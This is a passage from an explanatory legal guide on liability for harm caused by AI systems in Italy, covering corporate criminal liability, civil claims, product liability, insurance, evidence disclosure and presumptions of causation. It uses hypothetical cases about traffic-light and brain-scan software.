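A supplier's promise to pay the company's losses does not transfer the company's liability under Decree 231, as Studio Cataldi points out. A right of inspection that nobody uses doesn't help much either, because the prosecutor would ask for the inspection reports and the company would have none to show.

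#### Keep the records

Prosecutors have five years from the crime to charge a company. Once they do, the time limit stops running until the final judgment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Responsabilità degli enti a prescrizione quinquennale*. For a near miss in March 2027, they could bring a charge as late as March 2032.

The crime is complete only when the danger arises, which may be years after the sale. The traffic company should therefore keep its test results for as long as any city uses the software, and for at least five years afterwards. The AI Act requires deployers to keep their logs for at least six months, which is far too short for this purpose.

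Records written after the event don't protect the company. A test report dated January whose file was created in April, a week after the near miss, would damage the defence more than having no report. Storing each report with the version of the software it covers makes it much easier to answer a suspicion of backdating.

#### Inform the supervisory body

The supervisory body checks that the organisational model works. It should receive the register, fault reports, stop test results, and an account of what the company did about them. In small companies, the directors can act as the supervisory body.

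Rinaldini worries most that the usual members, often lawyers and accountants, cannot judge whether an AI system is adequately overseen and would passively receive information they cannot check. She suggests regular reports from the technical staff, alarm thresholds agreed in advance, and outside experts or members who know data science. For the traffic company, a simple threshold would be any case of conflicting green lights, even on a test bench.

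The supervisory body's independence matters as much as its expertise. At ThyssenKrupp, one member of the body was also the manager responsible for safety, so he was supposed to check his own work, and the courts held this against the company. If the body's minutes record "no issues" every quarter while engineers are reporting sensor faults, the court will conclude that the reports never reached the body or that nobody on it understood them.

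### What if the system was bought in, or its developer is foreign?

A company that only uses a high-risk system it bought is not normally liable for tests the developer skipped, because the company's staff commit the crime only if they intentionally omit human oversight. Suppose a private clinic buys software that reads brain scans. If the software is unsafe because the developer never tested it on older patients, the developer is the natural defendant. The clinic becomes the natural defendant if its director ends all human oversight of the software to save on doctors' pay.

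A buyer takes on more responsibility if it resells the software under its own name. It then becomes the provider under the AI Act and, for the purposes of the crime in Article 437-bis, places the system on the market. The explanatory report also says the government wanted the article to cover importers and distributors. An Italian firm that imports American traffic software and sells it to cities could therefore face a charge, even though it wrote none of the code. It should ask for the test results before the first sale.

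A foreign developer can also be liable. Italian law treats a crime as committed in Italy if any part of the conduct, or its result, happened there. If an omission in California endangers drivers in Bologna, the danger is probably such a result. In 2020 the Court of Cassation held that a foreign company is liable under Decree 231 for crimes committed in Italy, wherever its headquarters are and whether or not its home country's law requires an organisational model. A developer with a serious compliance system at home should be able to rely on it, but would have to show that it served the same function as an Italian model.

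EU countries recognise each other's financial penalties, but a developer with no assets in the EU might not pay a fine. A ban on public contracts avoids this problem because Italian public bodies can apply it without help from abroad.

Italian case law limits the parallel charges that Meta feared companies in the same group could face. A parent company is not liable just because it belongs to the group and benefits from the group's success. Someone acting for the parent must have taken part in the crime, and the parent must have had its own interest in it. If engineers at the American parent decided to skip the test and the Italian subsidiary knowingly sold the result, charging both companies would be reasonable.

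### Does Italy overregulate AI?

Industry observers object that companies may face criminal charges before the technical standards and guidance for the AI Act are ready, according to *AI, Italy goes criminal*, an article on Decode39, an English-language news site about Italy. An unnamed source in the article says that Italy has "a culture where criminal liability is everywhere", and the article cites the conviction of the former railway chief Mauro Moretti over the Viareggio disaster. The critics also see a contradiction in government policy, because the cabinet approved measures to attract data centres in the same meeting as the decree.

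Meta warned that companies might limit what their systems can do in Italy, since engineers and compliance staff could go to prison for breaking standards that nobody had defined.

The complaint about missing standards is sound. The prediction about investment is much weaker, because Decode39 gives no figures and names no company that has changed its plans. Data centres are also a poor test, since a company can run one in Italy without developing or selling a high-risk system there. Investors choose data-centre sites partly for electricity, land and permits, which Article 437-bis does not affect.

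Rinaldini defends the government's choice to keep the crime narrow. The crime does not cover every misuse of AI or every breach of the AI Act, and merely using AI does not expose a company to liability for it. She thinks the law balances safety and innovation, at least on paper. Her argument answers the claim that the decree burdens all companies alike, but it does not help developers work out which safeguards are enough.

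A company could also complain of double punishment if it received an AI Act fine and a Decree 231 fine for the same failure. EU law sometimes allows two sets of proceedings, provided that the authorities coordinate them and the total penalty is proportionate. The traffic company could therefore ask the second authority to take the first fine into account, but it might still receive a second fine.

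#### The burden on small firms

BtBoresette, an Italian business site, says the new rules are hardest on small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of the Italian economy and have limited resources for compliance. It reports that 71 per cent of large Italian companies have started at least one AI project, but its statistics don't cover smaller firms.

Most small firms should have little to do. A workshop that uses a chatbot for letters and a program for invoices can list both on one page, note why neither is high-risk, and tell staff not to publish altered images or voices of real people without written consent. This might take an afternoon. Such a firm probably doesn't need to buy a full set of AI procedures from a consultant.

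Small developers are in a much harder position. A start-up with ten employees that makes software for reading brain scans needs nearly the same tests, records and independent checks as a large manufacturer. If it is convicted under Article 437-bis, the fine starts at €154,800 before any reduction, even at the lowest quota value. That could be a year's pay for several engineers. The AI Act is more lenient with small firms, capping their fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. A lower minimum number of quotas for gross negligence would have let Italian courts be similarly lenient, without weakening the punishment for a company that knowingly endangered people.

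## Choosing whom to sue and on what legal ground

Fines that companies pay under Decree 231 go to the State, so anyone harmed by a company's AI system must claim compensation separately. Decree 160 creates no new right to compensation and, according to Mondaq, no new strict liability (liability without fault). Its disclosure orders and presumption of causation only help claimants who already have a ground for suing under another law, so a lawsuit that relied on Decree 160 alone would fail.

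Suppose that in March 2027 a sensor fails at a junction in Bologna, and the traffic software gives a green light to both a pedestrian and the cars crossing her path. A car hits her. Her losses from medical costs, lost earnings and a permanent injury total €400,000. The company that sold the software to the city in January has liability insurance that covers up to €250,000.

### Which grounds does Italian law offer?

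| Ground | Possible defendants | What the claimant proves | How the defendant escapes | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (Civil Code, Article 1218) | The other party to the contract | The contract, the loss and its cause; she need only allege the breach | Proves that it performed, or that something beyond its control prevented it | 10 years |
| Fault (Article 2043) | Anyone at fault | Fault, damage and causation | Disputes her evidence | 5 years |
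| Dangerous activity (Article 2050) | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity is dangerous and caused the damage | Proves that it took every suitable precaution | 5 years |
| Thing in custody (Article 2051) | Whoever controls the thing | That the thing caused the damage | Proves a fortuitous event | 5 years |
| Defective product (Consumer Code, Articles 114–127) | The manufacturer and sometimes others in the supply chain | Defect, damage and causation | Proves one of the exemptions in the law | 3 years from discovery, and normally 10 from the sale |

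The pedestrian should work to a shorter deadline than the table suggests, because claims for damage caused by road traffic normally expire after two years.

She has no contract with the company or the city, so she cannot sue either of them in contract. For a hospital patient, contract is often the best ground. Under a 2017 law, a hospital is liable to its patients in contract, while a doctor it employs is normally liable only for fault. If software misses a stroke on a brain scan and no doctor checks the result, the patient can sue the hospital without proving who was careless. The patient must still prove that the missed diagnosis caused the disability, a requirement the Court of Cassation confirmed in 2019.

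Claimants can sue the widest range of defendants for fault, including a subcontractor who trained the model. They also need the most evidence for a fault claim, because they have to identify what the defendant should have done differently. The pedestrian would have to show that a competent developer would have tested for sensor failure and that this company did not.

The rule on dangerous activities, Article 2050, reverses much of that burden, but only if a court accepts that running or supplying traffic software is dangerous. Courts have applied the rule to explosives, gas cylinders and the manufacture of medicines, and until 2018 Italian law extended it to the processing of personal data. The AI Act's high-risk label helps the pedestrian a little, but it can't be enough, because software that ranks CVs has the same label. The city would also argue that traffic lights make a junction safer.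 She could answer that the court should consider how likely and how serious the harm is when they fail. Her argument under Article 2050 is uncertain, so she would do better to plead it as an alternative.

Article 2051 suits her case against the city much better. The city controls the traffic lights, and she only has to prove that they caused the accident. It is debatable whether software alone is a "thing", but she can base her claim on the lights themselves. Even if it was careful, the city is then liable unless it proves a fortuitous event, meaning something unforeseeable and unavoidable that broke the link between the lights and the injury.

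The city would probably argue that the two green lights lasted only nine seconds, too short a time for anyone to intervene. Italian courts sometimes excuse a road's owner when a hazard appears too suddenly to remove, such as oil that a lorry has just spilled. The pedestrian has the stronger argument here because the fault, unlike the oil, was inside the city's own system and had been there since January. The city might do better to show that she was partly to blame, for instance because she was looking at her phone and did not see the car. If a court put her share of the blame at 20 per cent, her compensation would fall to €320,000.

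Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides a separate ground for claims about personal data. A person could use it if, for example, a company unlawfully processed their data in a CV-ranking tool. The *Relazione illustrativa*, the Italian government's explanatory report on the draft, says that Article 16(3) does not affect these claims or claims for defective products.

### Defective products and the new EU rules

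The 1985 directive on defective products already required no proof of fault, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product, as AboutPharma's *Responsabilità da prodotto difettoso e dispositivi medici* (2026) explains. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose, counts software as a product.

Italy has done so, days before the deadline. According to Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026), Legislative Decree 211 of 6 November 2026 rewrites Articles 114 to 127 of the Consumer Code. The decree appeared in the Official Gazette on 21 November and takes effect on 6 December. The new rules cover products that a business places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone years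 later.

In May the EU corrected the directive's starting date so that the new rules would cover products placed on the market on 9 December itself. AboutPharma pointed out that the Italian draft, the Italian government's *Atto del Governo n. 434* (2026), still had the uncorrected wording, which would have left that day's products under the old rules. Innovation Post gives a date for the published decree that matches the correction.

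The date applies to each unit, not the model, so two identical scanners in the same hospital may come under different rules. AboutPharma expects many lawsuits to begin with a dispute over when a particular unit entered the market, and suggests invoices and device identifiers as evidence. Software doesn't have serial-numbered units in the same way. The natural date for the traffic software is January 2027, when the company supplied it to the city, so the new rules apply. If the city had bought it in 2025, the pedestrian would have to argue under the old rules that software is a product. A major update could help her, because the directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as entering the market again when it is changed.

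#### When is software defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same test applies to software whether it comes inside a device, as a download or through the cloud. The rules don't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, but a company that builds a faulty open-source component into a commercial product is liable for that product.

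According to Innovation Post, a court deciding whether an AI product is defective has to consider how the product might behave as it continues to learn, how it will foreseeably interact with other products, and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements. An older version is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Suppose the traffic software learns that few people cross a road at night, and by summer it has cut the pedestrian phase to four seconds, which is too short for an elderly man to get across. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Under the new Article 118, it loses that defence if the product was still under its control and the defect came from the software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The traffic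 company updates the software remotely, so it would have difficulty defending itself by arguing that the defect came from what the software learned after January.

This isn't a general duty to update products forever. The company also shouldn't be liable for the city's refusal to install a safety update, because the directive's preamble treats that as outside the manufacturer's control.

#### Who answers for the defect?

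The manufacturer of the finished product is the main defendant. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable. If one company made the signal controller and another made the software inside it, the pedestrian can sue both. Anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, which could include the city if its technicians removed a device that prevented conflicting green lights.

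If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer, the authorised representative and the logistics company that stores and ships the product can also be liable, according to Mondaq. Distributors and online platforms may be liable if they fail to identify a responsible business. These rules work best for physical goods. If the city had licensed the software over the internet from an American developer, there might be no importer or logistics company, and the pedestrian would depend on finding an authorised representative. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint one, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027.

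#### What can the court presume?

Product law has presumptions separate from the one in Decree 160, and the pedestrian can already use them. A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctions. Two conflicting green lights are an obvious malfunction. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, as a collision clearly is here. The company can rebut both presumptions.

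If a product is technically complex and proving the defect or the cause would be excessively difficult, the directive may also let a claimant show only that it is likely. A patient whose scan the software misread will probably need this rule more than the pedestrian does, because nobody can see the software's mistake from the outside.

Decree 211 also presumes that a product is defective if a court has already found another from the same series defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The rule has a precedent in a 2015 judgment on pacemakers, in which the EU Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because its series had an abnormal risk of failure. If a court in Turin had already found the same version of the traffic software defective, the pedestrian in Bologna could try to rely on that finding. Identical copies of a program seem even more alike than two pacemakers,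 but an Italian court would still have to decide what counts as a "series" of software.

For a 2027 accident, these presumptions make the product claim stronger than one based on the AI Act, whose high-risk duties will not yet apply to the company. She still has to prove that both lights were green, for example with dashboard camera footage or the driver's testimony.

#### Who cannot use product liability?

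Only natural persons can bring this kind of claim. A delivery driver injured at the junction could claim for his injuries even though he was working, but the firm that owns the wrecked van could not claim for the van. The firm would have to sue for fault or under Article 2051. According to Cybersecurity360, companies and professionals can still use most of Decree 160's civil rules when they sue on those grounds, whether against a developer or a business that used the system.

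#### Can she combine the grounds?

The pedestrian can sue the company for a defective product and the city under Article 2051 in the same lawsuit. According to the directive's text published by the Council of the EU, national law lets injured people claim on contractual and other grounds besides product liability. An earlier version published by the European Parliament gives fault, the warranty against hidden defects and operators' strict liability as examples.

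EU law limits the choice of legal ground, because member states may not keep product liability rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive's. In 2002 the EU Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that claimants could not use a more favourable national regime that rested on the same basis as the directive. If the pedestrian sued the company under Article 2050 only for selling defective software, the company could object that this was really a product liability claim. The objection wouldn't help the city, because she is suing it as the operator of the lights.

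### What to do before suing

#### Choose the court

Defendants in Italy can normally insist on a court in their own area or the place of the accident. Article 16(4) of the decree adds the court where the injured person lives, provided that she was acting outside any trade or profession. If the pedestrian was a tourist from Palermo, she can sue the Bologna company and the city in Palermo. A self-employed courier hit while making a delivery probably could not. (Cybersecurity360 cites this rule as Article 16(2), but Mondaq's number is also the one in the draft.)

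A claimant can sue in her home court but doesn't have to. The Italian government's report contrasts this with the ordinary consumer court, which is mandatory. She may prefer Bologna if the witnesses and the equipment are there. The rule has little effect when the developer is based in France, because EU law decides where she can sue a defendant from another member state. For an accident, that is usually the place where the harm occurred.

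#### Ask about insurance

Under Article 20, the pedestrian can ask anyone she intends to sue whether a liability policy covers the damage. They must reply within thirty days and give the policy details and the insurer's name. She should write to both the company and the city.

The letter should also demand compensation. In the draft, the thirty days run from that demand, and a written demand also restarts the limitation period. Another reason to write early is that many Italian liability policies are "claims made", which means they cover only claims that reach the insured while the policy is running. If the company's policy expires in June and she first writes in July, that policy may pay nothing.

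According to the explanatory report, she can sue without making this enquiry. If the company ignores her, the court may count its silence as evidence against it. That is a rather weak sanction, because she still won't know who the insurer is. The report does not list policy limits or exclusions among the details the company must give, so she should ask for the full policy text, though she may not get it.

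### Suing the insurer directly

A liability insurer in Italy normally owes money to its customer, not the victim. If the customer is insolvent or uncooperative, the victim may struggle to get the insurance money. The decree lets the victim sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limit. The government modelled this on the claim that road accident victims already have against motor insurers.

The person allegedly responsible must also be a party to the case, so the pedestrian cannot sue the traffic company's insurer alone. This requirement prevents one court from finding that the software caused the accident and another from finding, in a later dispute between the insurer and the company, that it did not. The requirement may also delay the case if the company is abroad, because she has to serve the papers on the company there.

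The decree protects the pedestrian less than motor insurance law does. A motor insurer generally has to pay the victim even if it has a complaint against its customer. Under Article 20, the insurer can use any defence under the policy against the victim, as long as the defence arose before the accident. If the company stopped paying its premiums and lost its cover before March, the pedestrian gets nothing from the insurer. She may also lose out if the company obtained the policy by describing its product as software that only analyses traffic.

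The insurer cannot use defences that arise after the accident against the pedestrian. Suppose the company waits four months to report the accident, and the policy lets the insurer reduce its payment for late notice. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian in full, up to the policy limit, and can then recover the reduction from the company. This right of recourse covers whatever the insurer could have refused to pay under the contract. The insurer therefore bears the risk that the company cannot repay it. Under the draft, the pedestrian has the same time limit for suing the insurer as for suing the company.

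Italian liability insurance does not cover harm that the insured causes intentionally. If a manager knowingly skipped the sensor tests to meet a deadline, a decision made before the accident, the insurer might refuse to pay. The pedestrian could answer that skipping a test is different from intending to injure someone, and that the manager's state of mind isn't automatically the company's. An injured person who can win by proving negligence therefore has reason to be careful about accusing the company of acting intentionally.

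### Who pays the pedestrian's €400,000?

If the company is liable, its insurer pays €250,000, the policy limit, and the company must pay the remaining €150,000 itself.

If the city is liable too, Article 2055 of the Civil Code makes the city and the company each liable to her for the whole sum. She can collect the missing €150,000 from the city or its insurer, and the two defendants can settle their shares between themselves. If the court finds the company three-quarters responsible and the city one-quarter, the company's share is €300,000, of which its insurer has already paid €250,000. The city's share is €100,000, so if it has paid her €150,000, it can recover €50,000 from the company.

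| Situation | Company's insurer | Company | City | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company is liable, and it can pay | €250,000 | €150,000 | – | – |
| Only the company is liable, and it is insolvent | €250,000 | – | – | €150,000 |
| Both are liable, and both can pay (after settling their shares) | €250,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 | – |
| Both are liable, and the company is insolvent | €250,000 | – | €150,000 | – |
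| Both are liable, the company is insolvent and its policy excludes AI | – | – | €400,000 | – |

The table shows why she should sue the city even if the company is plainly more at fault. A city is unlikely to run out of money, but a small software company facing several claims may well do so.

She should also consider suing the driver. Article 2054 of the Civil Code presumes that a driver who hits someone is liable unless he proves that he did everything possible to avoid the damage. A green light alone does not prove this. If he was speeding, or could have seen her in time to brake, he shares the liability. His compulsory motor insurance has a minimum limit of more than €6 million for personal injury, so it could cover the full €400,000 and make the software company's limit irrelevant. If he was driving carefully and she stepped out from behind a bus, he may not be liable, and she can then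 claim only against the company and the city.

The €250,000 may also have to cover more claims than the table includes. Many policies set one limit for all claims arising from an event, or for a whole year. If the same flaw injures people at three junctions in one year, they could have to share the money.

### Policies that exclude AI

The draft decree did not require AI developers or users to have insurance, as Sara Calì and Maurizio Hazan noted in *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (NT+ Diritto, July 2026). Accounts of the published decree do not mention such a requirement either. The right to sue an insurer does not help a claimant whose defendant has no policy or has one that excludes AI.

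Insurers have a reason to want such exclusions. In September, Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at the Italian insurance regulator IVASS, said that the market did not yet know how often advanced AI causes damage or how much that damage costs. His greater worry, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, was that an error in a model that thousands of companies use at once could produce serial and strongly correlated losses. Insurance works well when customers' losses are largely independent, as with house fires in different cities, but a flaw in widely used traffic software could cause accidents in fifty cities in the same week. De Pascalis also expects disputes about causation to be especially complex when developers, model suppliers, integrators and users are all involved.

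American insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors. In the Bologna case, software that times traffic lights does not generate text or images, so an exclusion for generative AI probably would not affect the pedestrian's claim, but one for any use of AI would defeat it. Other insurers see AI as a business opportunity, and the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018.

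An exclusion is part of the contract before the accident happens, so under Article 20 the insurer can use it against the victim. The direct action therefore does not protect victims from a policy that is too narrow. A policy that does not mention AI is better for the victim than one that excludes it. If it covers damage from the company's products in general, the insurer would have difficulty arguing that software is different, and Italian courts read unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them.

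The city can prevent this problem more easily than the pedestrian can, because it can read the supplier's policy before it buys the software. It could require the supplier to keep a policy with no AI exclusion and a limit of, say, €5 million per accident for as long as the system runs. Such a policy would have covered the whole €400,000 for the accident in March. A small supplier might find this cover expensive or unavailable while insurers cannot price the risk. The city would then have to decide whether to accept the risk itself.

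## Obtaining evidence and proving what caused the harm

The pedestrian in Bologna knows that a car hit her while her light was green, but not what data the sensors were sending, how the software reacted, or whether the company had ever tested the software with a broken sensor. Without that information she may lose, even if she sues the right defendants on the right grounds. Articles 16 to 19 of the decree help her get it and set out what the court can conclude if the other side withholds it.

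### Why injured people lack evidence

In an Italian civil case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the damage. This is easier than proving a crime, but according to Cyber Security 360, the producer, supplier or deployer usually holds the decisive information: the logs, the technical documentation, the parameters behind a decision and the arrangements for human oversight.

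Even the developer may be unable to explain a particular decision. Software trained on past traffic can contain millions of numerical values, and an engineer cannot look through them to find out why it turned one light green. People often call this the "black box" effect. In its withdrawn proposal on AI liability, the European Commission reported that members of the public saw this effect as an obstacle to proving fault and causation.

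Italian courts could already order a party to hand over documents under Article 210 of the Code of Civil Procedure. But they normally expect the claimant to identify the document and show that she cannot do without it, and they reject requests made only to find out what the other side might have. The pedestrian would struggle to identify a file she has never seen. Article 17 of the decree names the most important files and sets a test that she can meet without having read them.

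### What makes a claim plausible?

To obtain a disclosure order, the pedestrian has to present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. They must also make it plausible that the AI system's output is linked to the harm she suffered. Plausibility is a lower standard than proof, and Italian judges apply a similar one when they grant urgent interim measures before a full trial.

Her medical records and the police report show that a car hit her at that junction. The city's contract with the company shows that AI software was controlling the lights. She also needs evidence suggesting that the software gave the wrong signals, ideally a video from a passing bus showing both lights green. Without a video, she could use the driver's statement to the police that his light was green and her own statement that hers was too. One of them may be mistaken, but if both are right, the signals conflicted.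 The two statements should be enough for an order, though they might not win the case.

Saying that the city uses AI and that she was hit would not be enough, and neither would a newspaper report about faulty lights in another city by itself. But the court should not ask her to explain why the software failed, because she needs the documents to find that out.

Linking harm to a system's output is harder when the person harmed can't see that output. A patient whose scan was read as clear by software can ask another doctor to check it for signs of a stroke, but a job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking tool may not know her score, or even that she had one. Data protection law can help her before she sues. After a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, the EU Court of Justice held in 2025 that people in her position are entitled to an explanation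 of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

#### What to do before the lawsuit

The draft published by the Camera dei deputati lets a court order disclosure only in an action for damages, so the pedestrian has to sue first. The withdrawn EU proposal would have let a potential claimant ask a court to order disclosure before suing for damages, if the company had already refused to provide the evidence.

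She can still collect a good deal of evidence before suing. Under the 1990 law on administrative procedure, people with a legal interest in a public body's documents can ask to see them, and the body normally has thirty days to answer. She could ask the city for the contract, the maintenance records and any earlier reports of conflicting lights. If evidence might disappear, she can also ask a court to appoint an expert to examine the equipment before the lawsuit begins.

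She should write to the company and the city at once, asking them to preserve the logs. The AI Act's minimum storage period is only six months, and an Italian court may take longer than that to reach the evidence. A company that deletes its logs on schedule has a decent excuse for not producing them, but the deletion is much harder to excuse if she had already asked the company to keep them.

### What can the court order?

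Article 17 covers evidence specifically relevant to how the AI system works. The draft lists four kinds, which also appear in Mondaq's summary of the published decree.

| Evidence | What it might show about the accident | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Which sensor failed, and which signals the software sent | The company and the city |
| Risk management files (Article 9) | Whether the company had considered a broken sensor, and what it did about it | The company |
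| Relevant parts of the technical documentation (Article 11) | How the software should react to missing data, and the results of its tests | The company |
| Information on human oversight (Article 14) | What the control room could see, and how an operator could intervene | The company and the city |

These are only examples, according to the legal scholar Tommaso De Mari Casareto dal Verme, who analyses the draft in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, a digest edited by Orlando and Zampone (2026). The pedestrian could therefore also ask for emails about a postponed sensor test, but not for the company's sales figures, which are unrelated to how the software works. It is less clear whether the pedestrian could obtain the source code. A judge might reasonably ask first whether an expert could answer the same question by running the software.

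Under the draft, the order must be necessary for the claim and proportionate to it. A claim about nine seconds at one junction might justify an order for an hour of that junction's logs, a copy of the software version then in use, and the parts of the risk file that deal with sensors. It would not justify an order for a year of logs from all 300 junctions unless the first documents suggested that the same fault had occurred elsewhere.

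The court can make the order against the other party or anyone else who has the evidence. In the traffic case, this could include the maker of the sensor or a company that stores the logs on its servers. De Mari Casareto dal Verme notes that the withdrawn EU proposal limited disclosure to fault-based claims, whereas the Italian draft extends it to claims in contract and to liability without fault. The pedestrian can therefore seek disclosure from the city, even though her claim is based on its control of the lights rather than on fault.

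Only the person who claims to have suffered the damage can request this kind of order. If the company needs the city's records to defend itself, it has to use Article 210, which is older and stricter. This is a little unfair to a developer whose customer runs the system and keeps all the logs, although a supply contract can solve this by giving the developer access.

#### How does the court protect trade secrets?

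Trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from producing evidence, but they are a reason to control who sees it. Mondaq confirms that the published decree lets the court adopt protective measures. The draft refers to Article 121-ter of the Industrial Property Code, a provision Italy added in 2018 for trade secret lawsuits.

Under that article, a judge can forbid the parties, their lawyers and the experts from using or revealing a secret, and the ban continues after the case ends. The judge can also restrict who attends hearings and reads the file, and remove the secret parts from the version of the judgment that other people receive. EU trade secrets law requires that at least one person from each side, as well as the lawyers, keep access.

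In the pedestrian's case, the judge could let a court-appointed expert examine the source code on the company's premises and report only on how it handles a broken sensor. The logs for one afternoon probably contain no secrets. The judge would need to be more cautious if the claimant were a rival software company whose van had been damaged at the junction, because its engineers could learn a lot from the risk files.

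### What happens if someone refuses?

The consequences depend on who refuses and what they withhold. If a party to the case withholds one of the four listed kinds of evidence without good reason, the court can treat the facts the claimant alleges as admitted. If the party withholds something else, such as the emails, the court can only draw inferences from the refusal. Italian judges commonly use such inferences to support other evidence but are more reluctant to decide a case on them alone. The pedestrian should therefore ask for the test results as part of the technical documentation, and not just for "all correspondence about testing".

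The accounts differ on whether the court must treat the facts as admitted. Under the draft, it does so after weighing all the other evidence. Mondaq writes that it "may" do so, and Studio Cataldi also describes this as a power rather than a duty. The government may have softened the rule, or both summaries may be imprecise. The difference is probably small in practice, since even the draft lets other evidence prevail.

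De Mari Casareto dal Verme compares the draft rule to a legal presumption, and observes that it does not expressly let the company prove the opposite. He also suggests comparing it to the ordinary rule that nobody has to prove a fact the other side hasn't disputed. On either view, the company has some protection because the court must consider any other evidence already in the case. If a street camera shows that the pedestrian's light was red, the judge should not find that it was green just because the company withheld its logs.

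A refusal can establish only facts that the claimant has alleged, so she needs to be specific. If she alleges only that the software was unsafe, the court has very little to treat as admitted. It has nearly everything it needs if she alleges that at 17:42 the software gave a green light to both the crossing and the cars because it treated a broken sensor as an empty road, and that the company had never tested this situation. The rule should not extend to facts that the missing documents could not have shown, such as the pedestrian's lost earnings.

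Agenda Digitale advises developers and users of high-risk systems to keep careful logs and documentation, since gaps could count against them in court. Until the AI Act requires companies to keep these records, how much a gap should count is debatable. After December 2027, a company that never kept the required logs could hardly cite its own breach as a good reason for not producing them.

#### Would a €10,000 fine move a large developer?

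If a third party refuses to disclose evidence without good reason, the court fines it between €1,500 and €10,000.

| Type of case | Fine for a third party |
|---|---|
| Ordinary civil case | €250–1,500 |
| Claim under Decree 160 | €1,500–10,000 |
| Damages claim for a breach of competition law | €15,000–150,000 |

The fine might persuade a small sensor maker to hand over the documents, but would not, by itself, persuade a large AI developer. A company with an annual turnover of €2 billion takes in €10,000 in less than three minutes, and its lawyers could easily charge more than that to review the documents. It would also have a reason to refuse, because the documents might encourage people to sue it. Under the draft, the fine does not increase if the company keeps refusing.

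If the developer may itself be responsible, the pedestrian has the stronger option of suing it. As a defendant, it risks having the facts of a €400,000 claim treated as admitted. But she needs a real case against it, since the losing side in Italy usually pays the winner's legal costs. If the developer is American and she has no claim against it, she could ask a US federal court to order it to provide evidence. American law allows this for foreign lawsuits when the company is in the court's district.

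The government could have based the fine on turnover, as the AI Act does for regulatory breaches, or at least used the same range of fines as in competition cases. Complex AI products often combine components from several companies, so the crucial evidence may well belong to a company that isn't a defendant.

### When does the court presume causation?

Under Article 18, the court presumes that a breach of an AI Act duty caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The pedestrian still has to prove the breach and her injury. Agenda Digitale describes the rule as a reversal of the burden of proof, which is accurate for causation but not for the rest of the claim.

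The presumption matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the company broke its duty to test the software, and the court's expert thinks there is an even chance that the missing test would have revealed the fault. The pedestrian would lose under the ordinary rule, because she has not shown that the breach more likely than not caused the accident. Article 18 instead requires the company to prove that the breach did not cause the accident, so on the same evidence the company would lose.

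The defendant must also have committed the breach or be responsible for it. If the company skipped a test that the AI Act required only of the developer, this should not create a presumption against the city. The city would need to have broken one of its own duties, for example by leaving an untrained person to run the control room.

#### Does the rule assume what it is meant to presume?

The article applies when the damage "derives from" a breach. Read literally, this is circular, because the pedestrian could use the presumption of causation only after proving that the missing test caused her injury. Studio Cataldi and Mondaq describe the published rule in the same terms, so the government does not seem to have corrected the wording.

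De Mari Casareto dal Verme resolves the problem by reading a few extra words into the provision, so that the presumption applies when the claimant *alleges* that the damage derives from a breach. Article 16(2) of the draft supports him. It says that Articles 18 and 19 both apply only when the damage derives from a breach of the AI Act, but Article 19 deals with systems that comply with the Act. If "derives from" required a proven breach, Article 19 would cover little beyond cases where a system complied but its user did not. Article 19 makes much more sense if a claimant only has to allege the breach at that stage.

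The allegation reading might seem too generous. The AI Act requires developers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. If the traffic company forgot to register its software, the pedestrian could allege that this caused her accident. The company would then have to disprove it, which it could do easily because registration has no effect on a traffic light. A court could reach the same result sooner by requiring the harm to be of a kind that the duty is meant to prevent. This seems the best way to read the article, because it would give the words "derives from" some meaning without making the presumption useless.

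A harder issue is how much of the causal chain the court can presume. In the traffic case, the missing test led to conflicting green lights, which led to the collision. The article refers to the link between the breach and the damage, which covers the whole chain. This hardly matters for the pedestrian, because the bus video shows what the lights did.

How much of the causal chain the presumption covers matters a great deal to a patient. For example, the developer of brain-scan software might breach the AI Act by never testing it on people over seventy, and the software might then miss a 75-year-old man's stroke. Some strokes cause permanent disability even if doctors treat them at once. If the presumption covers the whole chain from the missing test to the harm, the developer has to prove that earlier treatment would not have helped him. If it covers only the link between the missing test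 and the software's mistake, the patient has to prove that earlier treatment would have helped. The wording favours the patient, but a court might hesitate to presume a medical fact from a breach of a testing duty.

The withdrawn EU proposal was narrower on this point because it would have required the claimant to prove that the system's output caused the damage. It would also have required that the defendant's fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

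### How can a defendant rebut the presumption?

The company can show that the accident had a different cause. The logs might prove that the software sent the cars a red signal and that a faulty relay in the signal box turned their light green. Or a video might show that the driver ignored a red light. The company needs evidence about this accident. It is not enough to mention that relays sometimes fail or that the software has worked well at other junctions.

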